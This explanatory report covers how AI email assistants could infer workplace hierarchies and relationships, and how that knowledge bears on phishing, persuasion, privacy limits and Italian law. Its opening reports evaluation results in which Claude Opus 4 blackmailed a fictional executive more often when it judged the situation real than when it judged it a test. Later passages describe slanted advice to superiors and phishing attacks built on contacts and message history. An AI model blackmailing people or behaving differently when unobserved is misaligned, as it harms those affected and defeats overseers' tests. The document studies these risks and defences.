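Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. The model blackmailed Johnson in 55.1% of the trials where it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it said it was a test. This may mean that models behave better when they think someone is watching, in which case tests underestimate the danger. But a model may say that a situation is real without treating it as real, and the two groups of trials may have differed in other ways.

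These rates describe 2025 models in a scenario designed to provoke them, so they don't indicate how often a current office assistant would do anything similar. The scenario does show that a model can use knowledge of who controls it to cause harm. In the bonus experiment, the models gave slightly slanted advice, which is much less dramatic but could happen in ordinary work.

### Models that were told and models that inferred

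Each of these experiments covers only part of the process in which a model would work out a real organization's power structure from its email and then act on its conclusions.

| Study | How the model learned about the people | What it then did |
|---|---|---|
| So and Imas | The instructions named its supervisor, and a document described the bonus | Recommended a budget |
| AlDahoul and colleagues | The request stated each person's status | Chose whom to help |
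| *Agentic Misalignment* | It read invented emails | Sent messages, including threats |
| ENTLORE | It searched a real company's altered records | Answered questions |
| Carlini and colleagues | It read real Enron emails | Described an employee's contacts, including an affair |

In the last two rows, models drew conclusions from real records with nothing at stake. In the other rows, models had a decision to make, but someone had written the relevant facts into the instructions or the story. The rates from the two groups can't be combined, even though one model found a real affair in email and others used an invented affair as leverage. A model that would act on a clear statement in its instructions might ignore its own uncertain guess, or it might act on the guess with too much confidence, as GPT-5.2 might have done with the emails before Ema's promotion.

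This gap matters less than it seems for formal reporting lines, because a company may well tell an assistant whom it works for, and Work IQ's directory tools can supply the rest of the chart. The two sentences that So and Imas varied are therefore fairly realistic. The bonus is less realistic, because few assistants would see a document about the CEO's pay when advising on a research budget.

The gap matters more for information that no directory records. An assistant would have to infer from messages that Carla relies on Gita, or that Ben is worried about his position, and it could be wrong. If it tended to please superiors and mistook a frequent internal client for its user's boss, as could easily happen with the legal analyst at Enron, it might favour someone who had no authority over it or its user.

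## Whether knowing the network makes manipulation more effective

Phishing means impersonating a trusted sender in a message to get someone to reveal a password, open a harmful file or send money. Researchers have tested it on thousands of people, so it offers some of the best evidence on whether knowing people's relationships helps someone manipulate them. Most of these experiments used a single fact about each target, such as the name of a friend or supervisor. An assistant that reads email could supply far more facts, but it is less clear how much they would add.

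### A password request from a friend

*Social Phishing* (Jagatic, Johnson et al., 2005) describes an April 2005 experiment on Indiana University students aged 18 to 24. The researchers collected friendships from public social network sites, then sent students an email that seemed to come from a friend. It linked to a website outside the university that asked for their university password. A control group got the same message from an invented person with a university address.

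| Apparent sender | Students targeted | Entered a valid password | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friend | 487 | 72% | 68–76% |
| A stranger at the university | 94 | 16% | 9–23% |

The message was the same, so the friend's name probably explains most of this difference. But the attack needed only one tie per student, which the students or their friends had made public. It didn't require knowing who was central in the network or how close the two friends were.

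Another part of the experiment suggests that a familiar name can persuade people even when the message makes little sense. Jagatic and colleagues meant to send students a message that appeared to have been forwarded from a group by a friend. Because of a coding error, each message went to the person who had supposedly written it, under someone else's name. Even so, 53% of the 260 recipients entered their passwords.

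None of the students had agreed to take part. The university's review board waived consent because a warning would have spoiled the test, and the researchers checked passwords without storing them. They also made messages appear to come from 810 people, some of whom thought a virus had infected their computers. Afterwards, 30 people complained and seven asked to be excluded. On the project's blog, some commenters called the experiment unethical or illegal, and nobody admitted being fooled. CNetS's *Social Phishing*, a page by the researchers' group, says early reports of the study started a debate.

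Companies have practical reasons to avoid such tests too. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) describes a company that sent simulated phishing emails to 14,733 employees over 15 months. The company cancelled one email that imitated fraud in the chief executive's name because the email caused internal confusion. This may help explain why there are few field experiments on authority at work.

### Emails from a supervisor

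One of the largest studies took place at an American university. For *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (2024), Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues worked with the university's security team, which sent simulated phishing emails to 9,129 employees. Lateral phishing comes from inside the victim's organization, usually from an account that an attacker has taken over. GPT-4 wrote half of the emails, and a communications professional wrote the other half.

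The model did about as well as the professional. Across all the emails, 12.2% of recipients clicked the link in the model's version and 10.9% clicked the link in the professional's. The apparent sender and topic mattered much more. These figures combine both writers:

| Apparent sender | Topic | Clicked the link | Entered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recipient's supervisor | Professional development | 21.5% | 10.9% |
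| A university office | A solar eclipse | 8.4% | 3.3% |
| An employee the recipient didn't know | A job offer | 4.7% | 1.1% |

People were ten times as likely to enter data when the email seemed to come from their supervisor as when it came from an unknown employee. The topic could explain part of this difference, since an unexpected job offer is a common kind of fraud, while a supervisor might well ask about training. A cleaner test would have sent the same request from all three senders.

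The supervisor emails were also more likely to be relevant by coincidence. Of the 463 people who entered data, 34 answered a questionnaire, and some said they had discussed professional development with their supervisor that day. The respondents rated the internal address and their confidence in the sender as more important than urgency. This is weak evidence about why some emails worked better than others, because so few people answered and all of them had been fooled.

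As in Indiana, the attack used public information, in this case the university's directory, which showed who reported to whom. An assistant that could work out the same reporting lines from email would add nothing in an organization like this one. It would add more where the organization chart is private, or where people rely on someone who isn't their boss.

Authority can also work without a real relationship. Jagatic and colleagues cite a test at the West Point military academy in which 80% of 400 cadets followed a link in an email from a fictitious colonel. Clicking a link is less serious than entering a password, so this rate isn't comparable with the 72% in the Indiana study.

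### When personal details help and when they backfire

Facts about a person's work can make phishing more effective even if they reveal nothing about relationships. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran a field experiment with about 7,700 people. They had a program search the web for information about each person and write an email based on it, which almost tripled the click rate compared with generic phishing.

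A smaller experiment with 101 people found an even larger difference. According to the summary in Schneier on Security's *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), 12% clicked the link in a generic email, compared with 54% for both personalized emails that a language model wrote without human help and emails by human experts. An earlier version of the study, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), reports that the volunteers expected marketing emails tailored to their background, which may have made the personalized emails seem less suspicious.

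Both experiments compared messages that used personal details from public sources with messages that used few or none. They show that an attacker can gain a lot without access to a mailbox, so the high click rates aren't evidence that knowing an organization's internal network makes manipulation more effective.

The survey in *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring what a colleague's name adds. In it, 180 American workers judged simulated phishing emails that a language model had written about their own jobs. The workers knew the emails were fake and said what they would do with each one.

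| Information the model had | Said they would open the link |
|---|---|
| Workplace | 31.9% |
| Name and job title as well | 36.4% |
| Responsibilities as well | 36.3% |
| A coworker and a shared project as well | 43.0% |

The last step had the largest effect, though it added a project as well as a colleague. Francia and colleagues also compared the emails by how the model presented the sender. People said they would open the link in 47% of the emails where a named person mentioned their coworker, 35% of other emails from a named person, and 31% of emails from a department. The researchers didn't assign these styles at random, and every email that mentioned a coworker also had the most personal detail, so the coworker's name may not account for the whole difference.

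The more detailed emails also drew fewer reports. Among responses other than opening the link, the share that reported the email fell from 37% for the least detailed version to 28% for the most detailed. In a real company, that could give an attack more time before the security team heard about it.

But personal details sometimes made workers suspicious of the emails. About a third of their written comments on personal relevance described it as a reason for suspicion. One person noticed an email about lesson plans because their job didn't involve any. Others said that the kind of request they received would normally come by phone or chat.

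The systems in the ENTLORE test often got a company's unstated relations wrong, and such mistakes could give an attacker away. An email to Dev that wrongly named Ema as his manager, for example, would probably make him suspicious. But an attacker who sends many messages can still succeed when many of the inferences behind them are wrong, whereas an honest assistant that made as many mistakes would be of little use.

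### What attackers did with hijacked accounts

An attacker who takes over a work account can see its owner's contacts and past messages. Ho, Cidon and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale*, studied how real attackers used this access. They searched 113 million emails from 92 organizations in 2018 and found 154 hijacked accounts that had sent phishing emails.

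Most of the attackers made little use of the information in the mailboxes. Ho and colleagues divided the emails into 180 incidents and found content specific to the organization or victim in only 7% of them. The emails addressed the recipient by name in just three incidents. Most of the other incidents relied on a supposed shared document or a warning about the recipient's account.

The attackers made more use of contacts than of content. From 44 of the 154 accounts, they wrote to at least a third of the people the owner had recently emailed. From 63 accounts they wrote mainly to people with no close connection to the owner, and from 39 to large numbers of colleagues. In some of the 44 cases, the attackers may have used the account's address book without considering who was close to whom.

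At least 11% of the hijacked accounts were used to take over another account in the same organization. Even these successful attacks gained a median of only one new account for every 542 colleagues contacted, far below the rate at which university employees entered data in response to a supervisor's email. The true rate is probably higher, because Ho and colleagues could count a takeover only if the attacker then sent phishing emails from the new account. The real emails were also mostly generic, while the university's simulated ones bypassed its filters.

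The attackers may have behaved this way because knowledge of relationships is of little use to them, or because it took too much work to extract by hand in 2018. Language models can now read a whole mailbox fairly cheaply, so the effort is less of an obstacle. Careful attackers may also have gone unnoticed. The detector looked partly for messages to many recipients, so it was more likely to miss an email written for one person.

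### Attacks on simulated Enron employees

*Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?* (Miao, Chen and colleagues, May 2026) tried to measure how much contacts and past messages make manipulation by a language model more effective. It simulated 149 Enron employees, each played by a language model using the person's past emails and a description of their job. Some of the simulated employees became attackers and sent phishing from their own accounts. The others kept working and were told to watch for phishing.

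No human being received these emails. An attack succeeded if the model playing the victim chose to click a link or open an attachment:

| Target | Without message history | With recent message history |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 22% | 33% |
| The account's most frequent contact | 21% | 48.5% |

Choosing a frequent contact made no difference by itself, but it helped when the attacker could also read recent messages, presumably because these provided something believable to write about. If this is right, a map of who writes to whom is much less dangerous without the text of the messages.

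Attacks on frequent contacts were about equally hard to detect whether the attacker had five recent emails or twenty. So an assistant limited to the past week of mail might still have enough email to be useful to an attacker.

Miao and colleagues also tested four kinds of workplace relationship, including reporting lines and contacts between departments. They scored how well the simulated recipients distinguished phishing from ordinary mail, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The recipients scored 0.81 when targets were chosen at random, but between 0.46 and 0.62 when the email fitted one of the four relationships, which is little better than guessing.

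These rates are much less certain than they look. Each comes from about 100 emails, which in the comparison above covered only ten pairs of employees. One or two gullible simulated employees could therefore change a rate considerably. GPT-4o mini, the small model that simulated the employees, may also have accepted any email that resembled its history, while a real colleague might have noticed an odd tone or asked the sender in person. The simulation can suggest what to test with people, but its rates don't estimate how often real employees would be fooled.

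### Does personal information make arguments more persuasive?

Phishing depends on a false identity, but someone can also try to change a person's mind openly, and the evidence that personal information helps with this is weaker. In the experiments reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. They rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

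Some of the models received personal information, such as the participant's initial opinion and reasons for it. Others were trained on such information and details like age, gender and party. Personalization moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on average, and no method of personalizing added more than 1 point. By comparison, models given a basic instruction to be persuasive moved opinions by 8.34 points, and instructing them to supply facts and evidence added 2.29 points to that.

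A well-known 2025 experiment by Salvi and colleagues seems to contradict this. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that personalization in that experiment raised the odds of persuasion by 81.2% compared with a persuader without personal data. If that persuader had an even chance of success, the personalized one would succeed about 64% of the time. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), however, describes the result as GPT-4 with demographic information beating human debaters. If this was the comparison behind the 81.2%, the figure combines the effect of the personal data with any advantage GPT-4 had over people.

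The two experiments also used different measures. The odds of persuasion don't show how far people moved, so many small changes of opinion could produce a large rise in the odds but a small average change in points. The result also depends on how good the generic argument is. If a model already gives everyone strong evidence, tailoring the argument to a person's age can add less.

Studies also differ in what they personalize. *Tailored to you* (2026) contrasts Hackenburg and colleagues with a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues, which matched messages to people's psychological profiles and covered marketing and health as well as politics. *Sensed but Not Told* notes that messages matched to personality or values can do better than generic ones. Personalization could therefore have a large effect in one study and almost none in another without either study being wrong.

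### From political opinions to requests at work

None of these persuasion experiments told the model whom a participant trusted or answered to. They tested how much more persuasive an argument became when the model knew things like the participant's age or politics. An assistant with access to Ben's email could learn that he does whatever Ana asks, and he may then act on a request that seems to come from her without needing to be persuaded.

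The outcome also differs, because someone can move three points on a political scale without acting on it, while approving a payment is a single decision that may be hard to reverse. *Sensed but Not Told* cites experiments in which a chatbot's style changed how much people trusted it but didn't consistently change how much they gave to charity. This is a reason to be careful about inferring behaviour at work from opinions, in either direction.

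The small effect in politics is therefore poor evidence that knowing people's relationships is harmless in an office. The finding is more relevant when an assistant openly argues for a decision, such as which supplier to choose. In that case, well-chosen facts might influence Carla more than anything the assistant knows about her. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate.

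### Who would use the knowledge

The evidence applies differently to an outsider who takes over an assistant, an employee who asks it about colleagues, and an assistant that steers people itself.

Knowing the network helps an outsider most directly, because an outsider's main obstacle is looking like someone the victim already trusts. The experiments in Indiana and at the large university support the idea that a familiar or senior sender makes deception more effective, and Carlini and colleagues showed that a model can find private relationships in a mailbox. A hijacked assistant could use those relationships to choose whom to impersonate, and might also be able to send mail as its user. However, the field experiments used public information, and only the simulation measured what message history adds. Access to a mailbox probably makes deception more effective, but by an unknown amount.

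We can learn little about this case from the phishing experiments, because an employee usually writes under their own name. Suppose Finn asks the assistant whose support he needs for a new supplier, and it tells him to speak to Gita. This is ordinary office politics, and probably good advice. If it also tells him that Ben is worried about his job, Finn could use that to put pressure on Ben. The closest evidence is Krackhardt's finding of a link between knowing the advice network and having a reputation for power, but this doesn't show that anyone would use such knowledge to manipulate colleagues. Finn may also already know most of what the assistant could tell him, so it would probably help a newcomer more.

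Existing experiments each cover part of the case in which the assistant itself steers people. Models in the bonus experiment gave slightly slanted advice, some models in *Agentic Misalignment* threatened to reveal a secret they found in a fictional mailbox, and those tested by Hackenburg and colleagues changed real people's opinions when told to. None of these experiments measured whether knowing real colleagues' relationships made a model better at influencing them.

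An assistant might also influence a decision without persuading anyone. If it arranged the meeting about suppliers and left Gita off the invitation, Carla might make a different choice. Experiments that measure changes of opinion after a conversation wouldn't detect this. The omission would also be hard to distinguish from an honest mistake, because an assistant that hadn't noticed Gita's influence would leave her out too.

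### Defences that don't depend on spotting a fake

Software can catch some phishing. In the study that Schneier on Security summarizes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified 97% of phishing emails in a test on 381 emails, with no false alarms. But three automatic detectors in the Enron simulation missed 94% to 100% of the emails that used message history and went to frequent contacts. One of the three looked for AI-written text, which will be a poor sign of fraud in any office where AI assistants draft ordinary mail.

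A company can instead set rules so that a convincing email isn't enough to cause serious harm. Suppose Ben gets an email that appears to be from Ana, asking him to pay a supplier's invoice into a new bank account. If the rules require him to call Ana on a number he already has, it doesn't matter how well the email imitates her. Francia and colleagues likewise recommend that employees verify requests through known portals or contact methods.

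The channel used to verify an email has to be independent of the one it came through. Ho and colleagues found that some attackers answered recipients who wrote back to ask whether an email was genuine. A supporting email from another colleague isn't reliable confirmation either. In the Enron simulation, attacks that used several hijacked accounts together succeeded 55–75% of the time. Office chat may be no safer if the same assistant can send both email and chat messages, because whoever controls the assistant then controls both.

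Jagatic and colleagues suggested digital signatures, which let a mail program check that a message comes from the person it names. Signatures would have helped in the Indiana study, where the researchers only imitated the friends' addresses, but they may not help if an attacker has taken over the real account or an assistant that can sign for its user.

Attackers will probably take over some accounts whatever a company does. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in the experiment with 7,700 people, recommends applying containment measures more strictly on that assumption. In Ana's office, that could mean that no single account can both change a supplier's bank details and approve a payment. An attacker who took over Ben's assistant would still need someone else to act.

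A phone call offers less protection against an insider or a biased assistant. If slanted advice from her assistant led Ana to request the payment, she will confirm the request when Ben calls. A second approver can help, provided that person looks at the original invoice and the competing offers. If both approvers rely on summaries from the same assistant, they may make the same mistake.

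## Which limits on access reduce what can be inferred

Payment rules can limit the damage from a deceptive email whatever its sender knows. A company can also limit what an assistant learns about its staff. It can restrict which fields, mailboxes and dates the assistant can read, what the assistant stores, and what it does with the results, but a limit that protects secrets may do almost nothing to hide who the managers are.

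### Headers without the text

Both large mail providers let an app read headers only. Microsoft's version, Mail.ReadBasic, leaves out the body, the body preview, attachments and "extended properties" (extra fields that programs can attach to a message), according to Microsoft's *Role Based Access Control for Applications in Exchange Online*.

Withholding the text of messages hides most secrets. For example, a language model found an affair in the Enron mail by reading the text of the messages. But subject lines stay visible, and some of them reveal secrets.

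Restricting an app to email headers does much less to hide rank or brokerage. Most of the studies that separated managers from other staff used no message text, and neither did the HP Labs study that found groups spanning different parts of the organization chart. An app with headers from every mailbox could do roughly what those researchers did, with similar errors. Google puts its header permission in the strictest of three categories, alongside permission to read whole messages. An app that stores such data on a server must pass a security assessment.

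A permission can also be too narrow for its purpose. Email Meter, a company that produces email statistics, needs the extended properties to link replies to the messages they answer and to calculate response times. Mail.ReadBasic leaves these properties out, so the company asks its Microsoft customers for permission to read whole messages, although it says its systems never read or store the bodies. For Gmail, it asks only for the header permission. Leaving out the extended properties doesn't fully hide response times, because an app can estimate them from headers, as Rowe and colleagues did.

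Google also offers permissions that cover only the message a user has open while an add-on is running. That is enough for an add-on that translates that message. Such an add-on could map its user's contacts only by keeping a record of every message it worked on.

### Which mailboxes an app can reach

Microsoft's permissions for apps that run without a signed-in user originally covered every mailbox in the organization. Microsoft acknowledged that this "leads to over-privileged applications". Administrators can now restrict an app to a chosen set of mailboxes, such as those in one region.

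Limiting an app to certain mailboxes is easy to get wrong because permissions add up. If an administrator gives an app access to Ben's and Carla's mailboxes but forgets to remove an older permission for the whole organization, the app can still read everyone's mail. Microsoft provides a command for testing the restriction, but it ignores permissions granted in Microsoft's separate identity system, so it could report that the app can't read Ana's mailbox when it can.

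Even a restriction that works may hide less than it seems to, because every internal message is in at least two mailboxes. Excluding the personnel department's mailboxes hides what its staff write to each other, but the assistant can still read the warning they sent to Dev in Dev's mailbox.

The strongest version of a mailbox limit gives each assistant access to one mailbox and prevents it from sharing data with other assistants. Such an assistant would struggle to find brokers, the people who connect otherwise separate groups, though it could still often identify its user's manager.

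### Time limits and stored memory

A few weeks of mail is enough for many of these inferences. Sims and colleagues mapped Los Alamos from 25 days of email, and Josephs and colleagues partly rebuilt Microsoft's organizational chart from one month. Limiting an assistant to the past 30 days would therefore do little to hide rank. The limit would hide older secrets and make it harder to tell whether Ben's quick replies to Ana reflect a lasting habit or a deadline this month.

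A time limit on reading achieves little if the assistant can keep notes indefinitely. After a year of reading one month at a time, its notes could cover the whole year. If Dev deletes the email in which he told Ema about his mistake, the assistant could still have a note about the mistake. The company would need to delete notes on the same schedule as messages.

If an assistant is banned from keeping memory but can still read email from any period, it can rebuild the network from old headers whenever it needs to. The ban might also reduce accuracy somewhat, mainly on questions like those about departments in the ENTLORE test, where a graph prepared in advance helped most.

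### Questions about colleagues and sending without approval

A company could tell its assistant not to answer questions about colleagues' relationships. That would block "Whom does Carla trust?" but perhaps not "Who should I talk to before I propose a supplier to Carla?", even though the answer to both is Gita. Blocking the second question too would take away some of the most useful advice an assistant can give a new employee. Even if nobody asked, the assistant could use what it had inferred, for instance by moving Gita's messages to the top of Carla's inbox.

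Requiring approval before the assistant sends anything doesn't reduce what it can infer, but it lets the user stop a message that would reveal a secret or go to the wrong person. Google and Microsoft both treat sending as a separate permission. Google puts it in a less strict category than reading all of a mailbox's headers. Microsoft's permission for apps without a signed-in user lets the app send mail as anyone in the organization, unless an administrator restricts it.

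Egbon (2026) warns in *Claude Can Help Manage Your Email Inbox* against letting Claude send email without approval. Approval protects people only if the user reads the drafts, and someone who approves fifty a day may stop reading them carefully.

### Replacing names with pseudonyms

A company could replace the names in its records with codes instead of withholding the records. This leaves the shape of the network unchanged, so every measure of centrality or brokerage stays the same. The codes only help if nobody can work out whom they represent.

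In Ana's office, replacing names with codes would quickly fail to hide who people are. Ana is the only person with exactly two contacts who don't write to each other, so anyone who knows this can find her code. The two teams have the same pattern of contacts, but Ana exchanges 60 emails with Ben and 50 with Carla. Someone who knows that she exchanges more with Ben can tell the teams apart and name all seven people.

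Creţu, Monti and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction data are identifiable even across long periods of time*, tested whether an attacker with one week of a known person's records could find that person in coded records from an earlier period. They used the calls and text messages of 43,606 mobile phone customers. The codes were different in each person's records, so the attacker couldn't just match them.

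Their program turned each week of someone's interactions into a profile, a list of numbers based on features such as how many contacts the person had and how much time passed between interactions. They trained it on sets of three profiles: h and h⁺ from the same person in different periods, and h⁻ from someone else. The penalty for each set was

max(0, ‖h − h⁺‖ − ‖h − h⁻‖ + λ)

where ‖h − h⁺‖ is the distance between two profiles and λ is a fixed margin. The penalty is zero only when the other person's profile is further away by at least λ. To identify someone, the program picked the nearest profile in the coded data.

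| What the attacker knew about the person | Correct when the periods were 1 week apart | Correct when they were 20 weeks apart |
|---|---|---|
| Interactions with direct contacts | 14.7% | 5.8% |
| The contacts' own interactions as well | 52.4% | 24.3% |

Random guessing would succeed about once in 43,606 attempts. With the contacts' interactions included, the right person was among the ten nearest profiles 77.2% of the time.

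The difference between the first and second rows is a reason not to pool data across users. An attacker with access to a single mailbox gets roughly the information in the first row, plus whatever the CC lines reveal, while an attacker with access to a service that combines mailboxes gets something closer to the information in the second row.

The study also supports the view that limiting access to a short span of records hides little. Giving the attacker 16 weeks of records instead of one raised the success rate only from 52.4% to 66.0%.

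Office email may differ from phone records, so the percentages don't transfer directly. An attacker inside a company would have fewer candidates to choose from and might know facts about colleagues that the program didn't use. People with more interactions were easier to identify, which suggests that managers and busy administrative assistants would be less protected than most. *Temporal fingerprints for identity matching* (2025), a study of online marketplaces, also matched identities across platforms at rates well above chance.

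Pseudonyms are still useful for a report on how much two departments communicate, where nobody needs to know who anyone is. They don't suit a personal assistant, which has to know who Gita is before it can write to her. Creţu and colleagues recommend legal and access controls for pseudonymized data, and suggest systems that answer questions without releasing the underlying records.

### What each limit hides

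This table estimates how much each limit would reduce what an assistant can infer if the company applied that limit alone. Estimates marked "study" rest on research with comparable data, and those marked "reasoning" do not. Most of the studies didn't compare the same program with and without the limit, so even the estimates marked "study" are judgments.

| Limit | Hierarchy | Brokers | Closeness | Secrets |
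|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headers only | Small (study) | Small (study) | Moderate (study) | Large, except for subject lines (reasoning) |
| One mailbox, no pooling | Moderate (study) | Large (reasoning) | Small for the owner's ties, large for others (reasoning) | Moderate (reasoning) |
| Past month only | Small (study) | Small (reasoning) | Moderate (reasoning) | Moderate (reasoning) |
| No stored memory | Small (reasoning) | Small (reasoning) | Small (reasoning) | Small (reasoning) |
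| Pseudonyms | Moderate (study of phone records) | Moderate (study of phone records) | Moderate (study of phone records) | Small, because the text can identify people (reasoning) |
| No questions about colleagues | Small (reasoning) | Small (reasoning) | Small (reasoning) | Small (reasoning) |
| Approval before sending | None (reasoning) | None (reasoning) | None (reasoning) | None, but it can stop a disclosure (reasoning) |

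The hierarchy column applies only if the assistant can't look up managers in the company directory. If it can, no limit on email access will hide the reporting lines.

Combining limits helps most when each one reduces a different kind of inference. An assistant that reads only the headers of one mailbox would learn few secrets and little about who connects distant teams, but it also couldn't summarize a message.

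### Information that should stay where it was shared

Access limits control what an assistant can read, but some harm comes from passing on information it was entitled to read. In 2004, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out contextual integrity, a theory of privacy in which information should flow according to the norms of the setting it came from. Whether a flow follows those norms depends on who the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared.

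Suppose Dev emails Gita in confidence about a mistake, and Gita's assistant later mentions the mistake in a progress report to Ben. The assistant had permission to read the email, but it broke the terms on which Dev shared the information. There would have been no violation if Dev had told Ben himself.

In *CI-Work*, Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents respect such norms at work. They invented 125 scenarios in which an agent had to search email, chats, calendars and other records, then send something to a colleague or an outsider. Each scenario usually had four pieces of information that the recipient needed and four that the agent should withhold. A language model simulated the records and judged what the agent had disclosed. Its judgments matched those of human judges 83–91% of the time.

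The nine models tested, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, disclosed at least one sensitive item in 15.8% to 50.9% of scenarios. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest disclosure rate but passed on only 53% of the information that recipients needed, while Grok-3 had the highest rate and passed on 95%.

Averaged over the nine models, agents disclosed something sensitive in about 40% of messages to superiors and 21% of messages to subordinates. Fu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that models have a rudimentary understanding of hierarchy. Reports to superiors may also call for more detail, which gives an agent more opportunities to include something sensitive. In either case, an assistant that behaved this way would tend to pass employees' secrets to their superiors.

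As the number of items of each kind rose from one to twelve, GPT-5 disclosed something sensitive in a growing share of scenarios and passed on less of what recipients needed. A real mailbox contains thousands of messages. GPT-5's violation rate also nearly doubled when the user listed possible sources without checking them for sensitive content, which users do in ordinary work without bad intent.

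These results come from invented companies and since-superseded models. More capable models may do better, though larger versions of GPT-4.1 disclosed more than smaller ones, perhaps because those overlooked the sensitive details.

The test also covered only facts that appeared in the records. An assistant might infer from several messages that Ben fears for his job. Nobody shared that information, so it is harder to say which setting's norms should apply. One reasonable answer is the norms of the most private message the assistant used.

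### "Only what the user can already see"

Companies often rely on the simpler rule that an assistant shows employees only data they already have permission to view. Microsoft says Copilot works this way, as John (2026) reports in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*. In the TikTok, a comedy sketch, an employee called Brenda asks Copilot for help with her goals. Copilot finds a restructuring file and advises her to plan for the end of her job in February.

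Brenda's case is possible under Microsoft's rule because many employees can open far more than anyone intended. Companies share sites with all staff, create public links and leave old group permissions in place. Microsoft calls this oversharing and lists it among the most common risks when companies introduce Copilot. Michael Bargury of Zenity told John that the company had seen many cases of agents revealing important information to employees who shouldn't have had it. Zenity sells security for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, and the article doesn't include the number of cases.

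Before AI assistants, many badly secured files were protected because finding them took effort. Bargury says companies built their systems on the assumption that "adding enough friction would deter overly curious humans". An assistant removes that friction, so a permission that did little harm for years can start to do more.

Correcting the permissions on the restructuring file would solve Brenda's problem, but it wouldn't stop an assistant from combining files that are harmless separately. Suppose Dev is allowed to open the meeting room calendar, the office budget and a list of IT requests. The calendar shows that Ana and Ema are meeting someone from personnel on Friday. The budget drops from seven salaries to six in March. One request is to move Ema's files to Finn. Dev's assistant could infer that Ema is leaving, although nobody decided that he should know.

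Someone who lets Dev open a file has not thereby agreed to let a program compare it with everything else he can open. The inference that Ema is leaving may also be wrong, since she could be moving to another office. The models Mai and colleagues tested were too quick to infer a connection from a suggestive sequence of emails, so an assistant might report her departure with more confidence than the records justify.

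Labels offer some extra protection, because a company can tell the assistant to ignore documents marked confidential. But in February 2026 Microsoft acknowledged that a coding error had let Copilot summarize confidential emails in users' own sent and draft folders, despite policies meant to prevent this. Microsoft said it had addressed the problem.

### The cost in usefulness

The main objection to stricter limits is that an assistant needs context to be useful. Fu and colleagues measured part of this cost by giving GPT-5 two kinds of additional instruction:

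| Additional instruction | Scenarios with a sensitive disclosure | Needed information passed on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8% | 93.0% |
| Withhold sensitive information | 21.3% | 81.0% |
| Consider the sender, the recipient and whether each item is appropriate | 22.1% | 84.9% |

Both instructions reduced disclosures by about a fifth, but the agent also left out more of what the recipient needed. A company could reasonably decide against using the instructions, particularly if a person checks the messages anyway.

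The objection is weaker against limits that match a particular task. A program that books meeting rooms needs access to calendars but not to email, and a program that finds unanswered messages can do much of its work from headers. Giving either program access to every full mailbox adds risk without much benefit.

The case for full mailbox access is strongest for a general assistant, because nobody knows in advance what its user will ask. Finn's assistant might need his whole mailbox to answer a question about a contract from two years ago. As a compromise, the assistant could start with recent messages and ask Finn before searching further back. He would lose a few seconds, but the assistant wouldn't read two years of mail every time he wanted help with a reply.

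### Italian rules on email records

Italy has unusually specific rules on employees' email metadata. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 6 giugno 2024* (2024), guidance from the country's data protection authority, covers the logs that mail systems create automatically. These can include each message's sender, recipient, time, size and sometimes subject.

The guidance builds on a workers' statute from 1970. If a tool could let an employer monitor staff remotely, the employer may use it only for certain purposes and needs a union agreement or official authorization. Tools that employees use to do their work are an exception. According to Garante Privacy, logs needed to run the mail system can fall under this exception if the employer keeps them for a few days, normally no more than 21. The draft had set the limit at seven days.

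Garante Privacy, Italy's data protection authority, explains that whom people write to, and how often, can reveal personal matters or opinions. Italy's 1970 Workers' Statute prohibits employers from investigating workers' political, religious or union views. If Ema and a union representative email each other often, that might reveal her union views even if no one reads the messages.

The 21-day limit does little to reduce what can be inferred, though, because it is only four days shorter than the period Sims and colleagues needed to map Los Alamos. It also applies to server logs but not to the headers of messages in an employee's own mailbox, so Dev's assistant could still read years of them. A company-wide index of headers would probably raise the same concerns as the logs, since an employer could use it to monitor staff.

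Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 29 aprile 2025* (2025) applied the rules to the Lombardy region, which kept logs of employees' email for 90 days. Microsoft had set that period, and the region's administrators couldn't shorten it. The region said it used the logs for technical support and had never used them to monitor an employee. DLA Piper's *The Garante issues first GDPR fine over employees email metadata privacy breach* (2025) notes that the possibility of monitoring was enough for the statute to apply.

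The authority fined the region 50,000 euros, 20,000 of it for the email logs and the rest for records of web browsing and requests for technical help. By then the region had signed agreements with the unions, and it continued to keep the email logs for 90 days. The law gave employees' representatives a say, but someone with access to the logs could infer as much as before.

The region had also split its browsing records among three suppliers so that no single supplier could connect a website visit to a named employee. Garante Privacy decided that this wasn't enough and ordered the region to have the names encrypted. When investigating a security problem, the region would also normally have to examine whole departments before individual employees. A company could similarly report on email contact between departments without ranking the people in them.

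More recent cases concern the messages themselves and employees' rights to their data. In June 2026 the authority fined the scooter manufacturer Piaggio 460,000 euros. The company had searched years of archived email to build disciplinary cases against two employees, according to PPC Land's *Italy fines Piaggio 460,000 euros over 112 emails taken from two staff*.

Italy's data protection authority fined an insurance company 50,000 euros in March 2026 after a former employee complained about its response to a request for his data, according to Simmons & Simmons' *What changes for data controllers after the Italian DPA's decision* (2026). The law firm Portolano Cavallo argues in *Corporate email and employee rights* (2026) that the decision may be inconsistent with the authority's earlier guidance. Employers therefore can't treat the Italian rules as fully settled.

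### Other European rules and the United States

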